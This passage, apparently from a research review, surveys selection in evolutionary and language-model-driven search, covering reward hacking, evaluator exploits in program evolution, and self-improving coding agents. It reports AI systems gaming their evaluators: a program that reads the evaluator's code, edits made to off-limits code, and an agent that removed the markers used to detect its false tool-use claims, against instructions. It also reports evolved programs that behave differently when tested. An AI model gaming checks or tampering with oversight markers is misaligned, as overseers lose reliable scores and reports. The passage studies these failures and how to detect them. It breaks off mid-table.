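None of these experiments compared selecting language-model agents individually with selecting them as a team. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* argues that a swarm performs better on its designer's objective when each robot's interest is more closely aligned with the group's welfare, but it also studies robots. Conclusions about AI teams are therefore inferences from simpler systems.

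Selection should work the same way for any agents that pass on their traits when a program copies them. Suppose several AI agents share a software project, and the search copies whichever agent completes the most tasks. A variant that takes the easy tasks, or withholds useful findings from its teammates, would score higher and spread even if the project suffered. Scoring the whole project would remove that advantage. This would work best if each team consisted of copies of one variant, since a weak agent in a mixed team can benefit from strong teammates. Copies do not necessarily behave alike. In Takata and colleagues' simulation, some clones stayed in one place at generation 100 while others roamed.

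AI agents also differ from these robots in ways that could make them more cooperative. Waibel and colleagues' robots could not remember past interactions, so they could not return favours. Floreano and colleagues note that reciprocity and reputation may explain why humans communicate honestly with non-relatives. AI agents that can recognise and remember each other might cooperate for the same reasons, even if the designer scores them individually. Agents built on language models may also start with cooperative habits from human writing, whereas the robots started with random networks.

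Some teamwork doesn't require sacrifice. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* distinguishes altruism, which lowers the helper's fitness, from cooperation, which raises the fitness of both sides. It describes robots that could push small tokens alone for a point each, or join others to push large tokens that earned a point for everyone in the group. Individual scores can also reward joint work when the agent doing it benefits.

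Selecting teams has risks of its own. Honest signals between teammates are no evidence of honesty towards human evaluators, who are not part of the team. Cooperative agents may also do badly with partners from outside their team. Muir says the pig-breeding company Newsham Hybrids used group selection and quickly got healthier, calmer animals. New owners later disposed of the lines because the pigs, which they called "a bunch of pacifists", lost fights when farmers mixed them with ordinary pigs. A designer who expects AI agents to work with outsiders would need to include outsiders in the test.

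## When does evolution raise the score without producing the intended ability?

Sometimes a search raises the score without producing the intended ability. Layzell's search for an oscillator, for example, produced a radio. The pigs that lost fights were a different case, because they did have the calm temperament their breeders had selected for. AI researchers call raising the score without the intended ability reward hacking, and Lehman writes that nearly everyone who works with evolutionary search has seen it. The cause may be a score that doesn't measure what the designer intended, an accidental pattern in the test, a flaw in the simulator, or a difference between how candidates behave in the test and elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues give examples of all four.

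### Scores that miss the intention

Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. He scored each one on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead of growing useful limbs, and some somersaulted to travel further. A tall body starts with potential energy, and falling turns that energy into speed. After Sims changed the test to let each creature settle before he measured its movement, creatures that walked evolved.

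Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, but both of the scores he tried rewarded some creatures that did not jump. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were motionless towers whose centre of gravity was high from the start. To exclude the towers, Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some scores rose nearly tenfold. The new winners had a large "head" on a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Both scores measured the height of one part of the body, while a jump lifts every part at once. Scoring the height of the body's lowest point at each moment would have excluded both tricks, though perhaps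 not others.

Scores also leave out requirements that experts take for granted. One search found a lens system that beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

### Accidental patterns in the test

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn new things without forgetting old ones. Each network met a series of objects several times and received a reward or punishment for eating them. Every generation, the researchers randomly changed which objects were poisonous, so that networks would have to learn the answers rather than inherit them.

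The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could eat every second object and be right every time without recognising any of them. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem, because eating every second object then worked no better than guessing.

### Flaws in the simulator

When Sims evolved swimming creatures, some twitched small body parts very fast and shot through the water at impossible speeds. His simulator advanced time in small steps using the Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant within each step. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, this method multiplies the energy at every step by:

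1 + (2π × f × h)²

Here f is the number of swings per second and h is the length of a step in seconds. With 1,000 steps per second, the energy of a part that swings once per second grows by about 4 per cent each second, while at ten swings per second it grows about 51-fold. The error is therefore easy to miss in ordinary movement but very large in fast twitching. After Sims fixed this and a similar flaw in how the simulator handled collisions, his creatures evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics.

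To save computing time, Nick Cheney's soft-robot simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and robots evolved to exploit this by having only a few. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground during one long step, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a strong force, which made the robots vibrate across the floor. To prevent this, Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time steps. The same system also produced the robots that crawled like inchworms and galloped like horses.

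### Different behaviour in the test

Charles Ofria studied how self-copying programs evolve to tolerate a high mutation rate. Some of the programs could perform tasks that made their code run faster, and he wanted to keep these gains from obscuring the effect of mutation. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

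Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. The organisms were short programs and had no intent to deceive. Ofria's test deleted faster mutants only if they were also fast in the test, so it selected for any mutation that made organisms behave differently in the two environments.

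Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose because organisms evolved that performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster than its ancestors. Ofria then tracked copying rates along each lineage in the main environment and deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors there. This second repair worked because, without a separate test, selection could no longer favour organisms that behaved differently during testing.

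### Why searches find exploits so often

Lehman and colleagues point out that an exploit is often simpler than the real ability. In the earlier example of an ability with five rare parts, the search needed about 5,000 offspring even when the score rewarded every part. An exploit that needs only one change, as rare as each of those parts, appears after about 1,000 offspring.

Some exploits are simple. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each repaired program by the number of tests it passes. In one case, the tests for a faulty sorting program checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, programs were scored by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which every candidate received a perfect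 score.

*How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) describes a re-examination of GenProg and two similar tools. Most of the patches that appeared to work, including every correct one, amounted to a single edit that removed functionality. Whether such an edit was a repair or an exploit depended on the bug.

Once an exploit appears, selection spreads it. Suppose one program in a population of 1,000 has an exploit that gives it the top score, its offspring all inherit the exploit, and each parent is the winner of a random tournament of seven. A parent lacks the exploit only if all seven contestants do, so the expected share of the population with the exploit after g generations is roughly:

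1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^(7^g)

This gives 0.7 per cent after one generation, 5 per cent after two, 29 per cent after three and 91 per cent after four.

The spread of an exploit can also reverse the effect of selection on the intended ability. Lehman relates reward hacking to Goodhart's law, a principle from economics: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The Price equation shows how this can happen in a population. In this made-up example, the number of offspring is proportional to the score:

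| Candidate | Real ability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E, with an exploit | 0 | 10 |

Without E, score and ability rise together, and selection raises mean ability from 2.5 to 3. Adding E makes the covariance between them negative, so selection lowers mean ability from 2 to 1.5.

### How often it happens

A collection of striking stories cannot show how common exploits are, and published experiments are a poor guide too. Lehman explains that researchers usually find these failures while setting up an experiment, fix them, and report only the final version.

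Software repair provides better figures because people can read a patch and judge whether it is correct. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a study in which 92 to 98 per cent of the patches from three tools passed the tests but were not good general solutions. A study of other patches put the figure at 73 to 81 per cent. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), researchers examined 84 patches that passed all the tests and judged only 11 correct.

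These are percentages of the patches that passed, not of all searches, and they reflect weak tests as much as evolution. RSRepair, one of the three tools in the first study, tries random edits without breeding from the best candidates. Its patches were about as unreliable as GenProg's, so any search that accepts any patch that passes an incomplete set of tests may have similar results.

### When language models write the candidates

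Exploits still occur when a language model writes the candidates, even though it can read a description of what the designer wants and random mutation cannot. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 runs in which a language model wrote programs for five tasks. For three of the tasks, the scoring programs accepted candidates that skipped most of the work.

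One task was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The winning program from one search method scored 5.06 times as high as the best of a large set of programs that the model had written independently, without evolution, but it scheduled only three transactions. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates scored at that level. But under another search method, all 40 winners scheduled every transaction.

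Even a rare exploit matters when researchers report the best of many runs. If 5 per cent of runs end in an exploit, the chance that at least one of 40 does so is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87 per cent.

Other exploits depended on details of the evaluator, the program that applies the criterion:

- **Data transfers.** The task was to plan cheap transfers between cloud data centres. Oved and colleagues found that the evaluator calculated costs from data in the candidate's own plan instead of the real network, so a plan could lower its own bill. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), a program written by Gemini 3.5 Flash for the same task searched the running code for the evaluator's functions, so that it could test its options and submit the best.
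- **Load balancing.** *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a search for ways to share work evenly among the "experts", or specialised parts, of a large AI model. One solution achieved a good balance by giving 97 per cent of the experts no weight.
- **Mathematics.** Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, on 67 problems. They found that it sometimes exploited approximate checks. For example, if an evaluator checks only at intervals of 0.1 that a function is never negative, the function can dip below zero in between.

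*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of how such an exploit arose. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a cache. The cache for a long prompt can take up as much memory as the model, so engineers use eviction policies, which are rules for which tokens to discard. The researchers evolved such policies and scored them on how accurately the model then answered questions about long texts.

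Two of four runs produced policies that were supposed to discard 88 per cent of the tokens in the model's cache. Both scored 95.6, which made the researchers suspicious because the model scored 95.7 with its full cache. They found that both policies kept every token. The original code sorted the tokens from least to most important, then kept only the end of the list. An edit had removed the second step, so the policies returned the whole list, and the evaluator never checked its length. With the missing step restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the best existing policy in the comparison scored 70.6.

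In the second case, a longer run, the search had found a genuine policy by round 1,073 that scored 90.7 while discarding 83 per cent of the tokens. In round 1,264, a candidate that kept every token scored 95.6 and replaced it as the best. This candidate lacked the same step, this time from code that comments in the file marked as off limits. The search software did not enforce those markers, and its standard prompt to the language model did not mention them.

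Keeping the whole cache was close to the best strategy under this score, because discarding tokens usually loses information, so a longer search would have been more likely to end in the exploit. The researchers changed the evaluator to count tokens at every stage and to treat a policy that exceeds the limit as invalid instead of giving it a low score. They also proposed rejecting any edit outside the permitted code. They corrected the two evolved policies by hand and did not repeat those searches, so it is unclear what the searches would have found under the repaired evaluator.

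### Checking candidates before they reproduce

A designer can also add a separate check between scoring and selection. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, had a second AI agent read each candidate's code and bar the candidate from becoming a parent if it seemed to exploit the evaluator. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and maximize the sum of their radii. No radius can exceed 0.5, so the sum must be below 13, and the best earlier results were about 2.635. Without the check, some candidates written by the stronger of two models scored above 10 billion.

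The researchers ran each condition twice. In the conditions without the check, they discarded all scores above 3 before reporting the best one.

| Model that wrote the candidates | Could consult records of earlier attempts | Candidates flagged | Best score with check | Best score without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
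| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that checking becomes more necessary as models become more capable. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and the percentages are based on what the checker flagged, which may differ from the true number of exploits. The check did not improve the best valid score in any condition. It used part of a fixed computing budget, so searches with the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

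Discarding impossible scores worked just as well here because the exploits were blatant. It would not catch a program that scored 2.64 by letting two circles overlap slightly. A cut-off can also remove real discoveries when nobody knows the highest possible score. In the data-transfer task, *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* discarded every score above 0.015 because genuine solutions had reached only about 0.01. That rule would also have excluded any genuine solution that scored more than about 50% higher.

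Extra tests can catch exploits that do not produce an impossible score. *Astor* (2018) describes a filter for software patches that generates new tests and runs them on each patch. It rejected 321 of 427 bad patches, or 75 per cent. For the scheduling task, Oved and colleagues recommend recording how much of the work each candidate program completes, which takes only one number per program.

Designers can also limit what candidates can change. *Let the Barbarians In* found that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) evolved code that trains a small language model as fast as possible. Each time their evaluator ran a candidate, it inserted its own data and its own formula for measuring the model's errors, overriding any changes the candidate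 had made to them. The search still reduced the training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds, but the restriction also ruled out real improvements to the formula.

### What exploits reveal, and what repair achieves

Exploits are useful for finding bugs. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a perfectly gentle landing. This led Feldt to propose using evolution to test software, and his work helped start the field of search-based software engineering. In another case, a search that played the Atari game Q\*bert found a bug, unknown even to the developers of one version of the game, that raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

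Researchers also often get the intended ability by repeatedly fixing the flaws that evolution exploits. Sims's creatures learned to walk and swim. In the video game NERO, robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb vertical walls. Once the developers fixed the bug that allowed this, the robots went around the walls. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg eventually produced working programs in each of their examples, after researchers changed the score or banned certain behaviour.

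Fixing a flaw in the scoring model sometimes only exposes another. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Fixing a flawed selection criterion removes the advantage of exploiting it, but does not make the intended ability easier to evolve. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) reports that researchers who had found most of GenProg's patches to be wrong wrote new tests that exposed the errors. When they reran GenProg with the stronger tests, it found no patches.

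## What should be selected when AI systems write the new variants?

GenProg probably found no patches under the stronger tests because its random edits rarely produce a correct repair. A language model can read the faulty program, work out what is wrong and write a specific fix, so useful variants appear far more often. When the candidates are AI agents that write their own successors, the designer must also choose whether to favour the agents that do their tasks best or those likely to have the best descendants, which are often different agents.

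### What changes when edits are directed

AlphaEvolve, the system that Georgiev and colleagues used on 67 mathematical problems, evolves programs in this way. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator. Language models generate edits from earlier programs and their scores, the evaluator scores the results, and an archive based partly on quality diversity search stores programs for further editing. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

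*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2026 AlphaEvolve was one of a family of systems that together covered research from the first hypothesis to the written paper. The paper adds that these systems typically keep the same AI judges throughout a run. Unlike AlphaEvolve, the newer systems in this section evolve the agent that writes the edits, and one also evolves the judge.

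Random mutation usually makes the transmission term of the Price equation negative, but a language model that edits the code competently can make it positive. The average candidate may then improve even if the program picks parents at random, so a rising score is weaker evidence that the selection criterion is good.

A language model can propose only what its training enables it to write, but this limits each edit more than the end result. In Core War, the model that Kumar and colleagues used wrote weak warriors without selection, but many rounds of its edits with selection produced strong ones. Still, the search cannot follow a path that requires an edit the model would never propose, whatever the criterion rewards.

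The information that the model receives before it edits also affects which variants appear. Most self-improving agents look at one failed task at a time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, also let an agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage. They model the chance that an edit fixes a fault as:

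chance of a fix = s × share of the suspected parts that are faulty

Here s is the chance of repairing a faulty part once the editor has picked it. Suppose s is 0.8 and a failed task depends on ten parts of the agent, one of them faulty. An editor that picks one of the ten at random fixes the fault 8 per cent of the time. If a second task failed because of the same fault and shares only four parts with the first, the editor can pick from those four, and the chance rises to 20 per cent.

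Their search raised the score of an open model with 35 billion parameters from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. It changed only the agent's harness, meaning the instructions, tools and procedures around the model. With the same harness, a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9 per cent.

### Choosing parents by their test scores

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its search starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The search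 then tests the copy and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code.

Every agent always has some chance of becoming a parent. That chance is roughly proportional to its test score and inversely proportional to how many working children it already has. In a simplified version, each agent's chance is proportional to a weight, which is its score divided by one more than its number of working children. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30 per cent and has one gets 0.15, so the lower-scoring agent is more likely to be the next parent.

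After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real Python projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model stayed the same throughout, but the agents evolved better tools, such as one that replaces a piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file, and better procedures, such as making several attempts and choosing the best.

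Two control experiments support the design. Progress soon slowed when the first agent made all the edits. A search without an archive, in which each agent replaced its parent, also did worse. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a search that modified only the current top scorer could have missed it.

The improvements transferred to another model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. The improvements transferred less well between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, only 4.5 points more than the first agent.

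In a separate experiment with the same method, the researchers scored agents on how rarely they falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent exploited the scoring and got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false claims, despite instructions to leave them alone.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, questioned this assumption. Their search judges a potential parent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants:

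clade score = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests and agent B passes 4 of 10. A's descendants pass a combined 8 of 30 tests, and B's descendants pass a combined 21 of 30.

| Agent | Own score | Clade's passes | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 6 + 8 = 14 of 40 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.40 | 4 + 21 = 25 of 40 | 0.625 |

A search guided by individual scores favors A, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine favors B. Animal breeders reason similarly when they estimate a bird's genetic value from its relatives, as in the quail experiment. Harris's theory of self-designing AIs also concerns the long-run growth of a lineage.

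The program chooses an agent by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each agent from a bell-like curve centred near its clade score and picks the agent with the highest number. The curve is wider when the clade has taken fewer tests, so a new agent that may have been unlucky in its few tests can still be chosen over one with a higher clade score. With 40 tests each, A would beat B in fewer than 1 per cent of draws. The curves also become narrower as the budget runs out, so the search explores early and concentrates on the leaders later.

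A second rule determines whether the program creates a new agent or tests an existing one. The program creates an agent whenever the total number of tests, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. Otherwise, it tests an existing agent once more, favouring those with good scores of their own. A would therefore usually get the next test, even though B is more likely to be the next parent.

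This second preference helps correct a weakness of the clade score. The search needs only one excellent agent at the end, but a pooled average penalises a clade with one excellent agent and many failures. Testing good agents more often gives their results more weight in the average.

Wang and colleagues measured how well three guides predicted an agent's later improvement, defined as the best score any of its descendants reached. One guide was the clade score, from which they excluded the branch with the best descendant to keep the comparison fair. The other two were the individual scores used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and by an earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

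| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | Polyglot, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clade score (Huxley) | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Own score (Darwin) | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Own score (Self-Improving Coding Agent) | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

When predictions based on more tests count for more, the clade score's correlations are 0.78 and 0.63, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the other guides. Without this weighting, its lead on SWE-bench almost disappears. Each correlation also comes from that method's own search, so the guides were not compared on the same agents.

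The researchers then gave all three methods the same starting agent, the same language models and 800 tests.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

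The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, and the same 60 tasks had also guided the search. Its saving in computing time is much larger, a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench and 6.9 on Polyglot. The clade score can't explain all of that saving, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine also stops testing weak agents early and starts a new job as soon as a processor is free.

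A longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the evolved agent solved 40.1 per cent and the starting agent solved 34.8 per cent. A leading human-designed agent using the same model solved 39.6 per cent, one task fewer than the evolved agent.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to every clade's true potential could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that proofs use no resources. It does not cover searches that estimate potential from a few dozen tests.

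### Making the improvement procedure evolve

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, hand-written procedure to tell each agent what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) makes this procedure part of the evolving program. A hyperagent consists of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The system still chooses parents by task score, adjusted for the number of children each has.

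The researchers ran each method five times. Hyperagents predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper with a median accuracy of 71 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero in its original form and 59 per cent after the researchers adapted its procedure to the task by hand. The difference between 71 and 59 was not statistically significant. The first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the progress was trivial.

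A transfer experiment is stronger evidence that the ability to improve had itself evolved. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and gave them 50 rounds, with the meta agent fixed, to produce agents that grade mathematical proofs. The best resulting agents had a median accuracy of 63 per cent, compared with zero when the original meta agent did the editing. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 for transferring only the task agent.

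Nobody had scored the meta agents directly, but selection on task scores had favoured them because they produced better task agents, and descendants inherited both agents. The evolved meta agents kept records of which changes had worked and notes for later generations. But the head start faded in a longer search. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could also evolve, the transferred hyperagents reached 64 per cent and those that started from scratch reached 61, a difference that could be due to chance.

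### Letting the evaluator improve

These methods all need a reliable test, which many tasks lack. For example, no program can determine whether a scientific paper is good. A test also stops being informative once most candidates pass it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine addresses both problems by evolving evaluators alongside the agents they judge. It chooses parents by the Huxley method and keeps the editable meta agent from *Hyperagents*.

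The search works in stages:

1. One evaluator scores all the agents, and the program does not change it during the stage.
2. Meanwhile, the search breeds rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, these are real decisions to accept or reject papers.
3. At a checkpoint, a rival takes over if it does better on the anchor than the current evaluator.
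4. The program then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and the next stage begins.

The program compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of accuracy, which the true accuracy should exceed with 95 per cent probability. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets an estimate of about 0.64, and one that is right on 85 of 100 gets about 0.78, so the program prefers the second. If every estimate is within 3 percentage points of the true accuracy, a replacement can be at most 6 points less accurate than the evaluator it replaces.

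Deleting old scores adds a lot of computation because the new evaluator has to judge some of the same work again. To limit this, each checkpoint comes after twice as many tests as the one before, which keeps the total rescoring below twice the number of tests. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control run, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents.

### Better papers, according to other AI reviewers

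For paper writing, the researchers compared their method with a search that chose parents the same way but kept one evaluator throughout. Each resulting writer produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers judged them. The table shows the percentage of papers each reviewer accepted.

| Writer | Search tokens | Sakana AI's reviewer | *Hyperagents* reviewer | Reviewer from fixed-evaluator search | Red Queen reviewer | Average |
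|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluator | 42.5 million | 1 | 12 | 64 | 10 | 21.8 |
| Red Queen, similar cost | 44.6 million | 2 | 43 | 81 | 29 | 38.8 |
| Red Queen, best found | 221.8 million | 5 | 40 | 86 | 31 | 40.5 |

The average acceptance rate rose by a factor of 1.78 at similar cost. One of the four reviewers evolved in the same search as the winning writers, but leaving it out only reduces the factor to about 1.64. The writers persuaded several AI reviewers, including ones that did not guide the search, but no human expert read the papers, so the result does not establish that the science improved.

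The researchers also used the search to correct a bias. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. After each replacement, the program collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded the next reviewers for rejecting them, whether or not the papers were bad. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of both AI-written and human papers, but its accuracy on human papers fell from 84 to 80 per cent. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the AI-written papers are as good as the human ones, and nobody checked whether they were.

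### Mixed results for proofs

For proof writing, the anchor was a set of proofs graded by people. Each prover attempted 20 Olympiad problems, and three AI graders marked the attempts out of seven. The hand-built prover in the table comes from an earlier project that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Prover | Search tokens | Mean score | Scored 6 or 7 | Full marks |
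|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | – | 4.07 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Fixed evaluator | 21.5 million | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, shorter search | 37.9 million | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, longer search | 88.0 million | 4.33 | 61.7% | 48.3% |

The shorter search gained nothing over a fixed evaluator. The longer one produced the highest mean score but fewer complete proofs than the hand-built prover. The standard errors were about 0.4 points, so the differences in mean score could easily be due to chance. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues called the wins in proof writing narrow in an earlier account of the project.

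The result depends on the choice of grader. The grader that had evolved with the best Red Queen prover gave full marks to 12 of the prover's 20 proofs, while the other two graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. All three gave full marks to 11 of the hand-built prover's proofs. Without the co-evolved grader's scores, the Red Queen prover's mean falls to 4.03, just below the hand-built prover's 4.08. The Red Queen prover may have adapted to what its own grader rewarded. But that grader also agreed best with human grades on the anchor, so it may have been right about some of the disputed proofs.

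Adding an evolved evaluator also helped slightly on coding tasks, which already have tests. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the Red Queen coder solved 23 of 28 unseen tasks, while the fixed-evaluator coder solved 21. On Polyglot, the Red Queen coder solved 119 of 166 tasks, while the fixed-evaluator coder solved 116, and the Red Queen search used fewer tokens.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor limits their method. Evaluators can drift if the anchor is biased, and even a good anchor keeps them accurate only about what it measures. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolve evaluation metrics together with agents' skills, and also rely on known answers to keep the metrics reliable.

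### Searching without test scores

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removed benchmark scores from the search. An agent read detailed records of earlier attempts at self-modification, including failed commands, and then edited a copy of itself. That copy made the next edit. Two lineages ran side by side for ten generations and could read each other's records. The researchers asked one lineage to build tools for things the agent could not do, and the other to get better at changing its approach when something failed. They tested the final agents only after the search ended.

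Every agent has exactly one successor in this scheme, so the covariance term in the Price equation is zero. All the improvement has to come from the transmission term, which here means the edits themselves. Agents can still check their edits before finishing, so some bad changes never reach the next generation.

| Model family and benchmark | First agent | Tool-building lineage | Adapting lineage |
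|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.3% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Terminal-Bench | 43.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4, SWE-bench | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4, SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4, Terminal-Bench | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |

The average of the two lineages beat the first agent in all six rows. One agent got worse on one benchmark, which the search could not detect without test scores.

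The agents built tools to solve problems they had while editing themselves, and some of these tools were also useful for other tasks. On 40 per cent of the benchmark tasks, the GPT agents used a tool for viewing selected lines of a file. They also built a tool for reading records of past edits, but used it only when modifying themselves. Selecting agents by benchmark score would have favoured this second tool less.

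Yang and colleagues also compared SelfSearch with a search that used an archive and scored each new agent on ten tasks. With DeepSeek models, both SelfSearch agents solved 87.3 per cent of 110 other SWE-bench tasks, and the best agent from the archive solved 86.4 per cent. SelfSearch cost $4.03 and the archive search cost $7.90. But a score on ten tasks is very imprecise. If an agent can solve 75 per cent of tasks, its score on a random ten will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. The result shows that SelfSearch can match a search with noisy scores, but not how it would compare with one that tests each agent on 60 tasks or more.

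### Which comparisons are fair

The system with the highest score in this section did not necessarily use the best selection criterion, because the systems used different language models. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5 per cent with a small Qwen model, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine reached 71.7 per cent with GPT-5.5. Evolving the evaluators accounts for little of that gap, since the fixed-evaluator search with GPT-5.5 reached 69.9 per cent. Scores also depend on the benchmark sample. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 50 per cent on 200 SWE-bench tasks and 53.3 per cent in the Huxley comparison, which used 60 tasks and newer models.

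Comparisons within a single study are more informative, although each one changes something besides the criterion or leaves the criterion the same.

| Comparison | What was equal | What else differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
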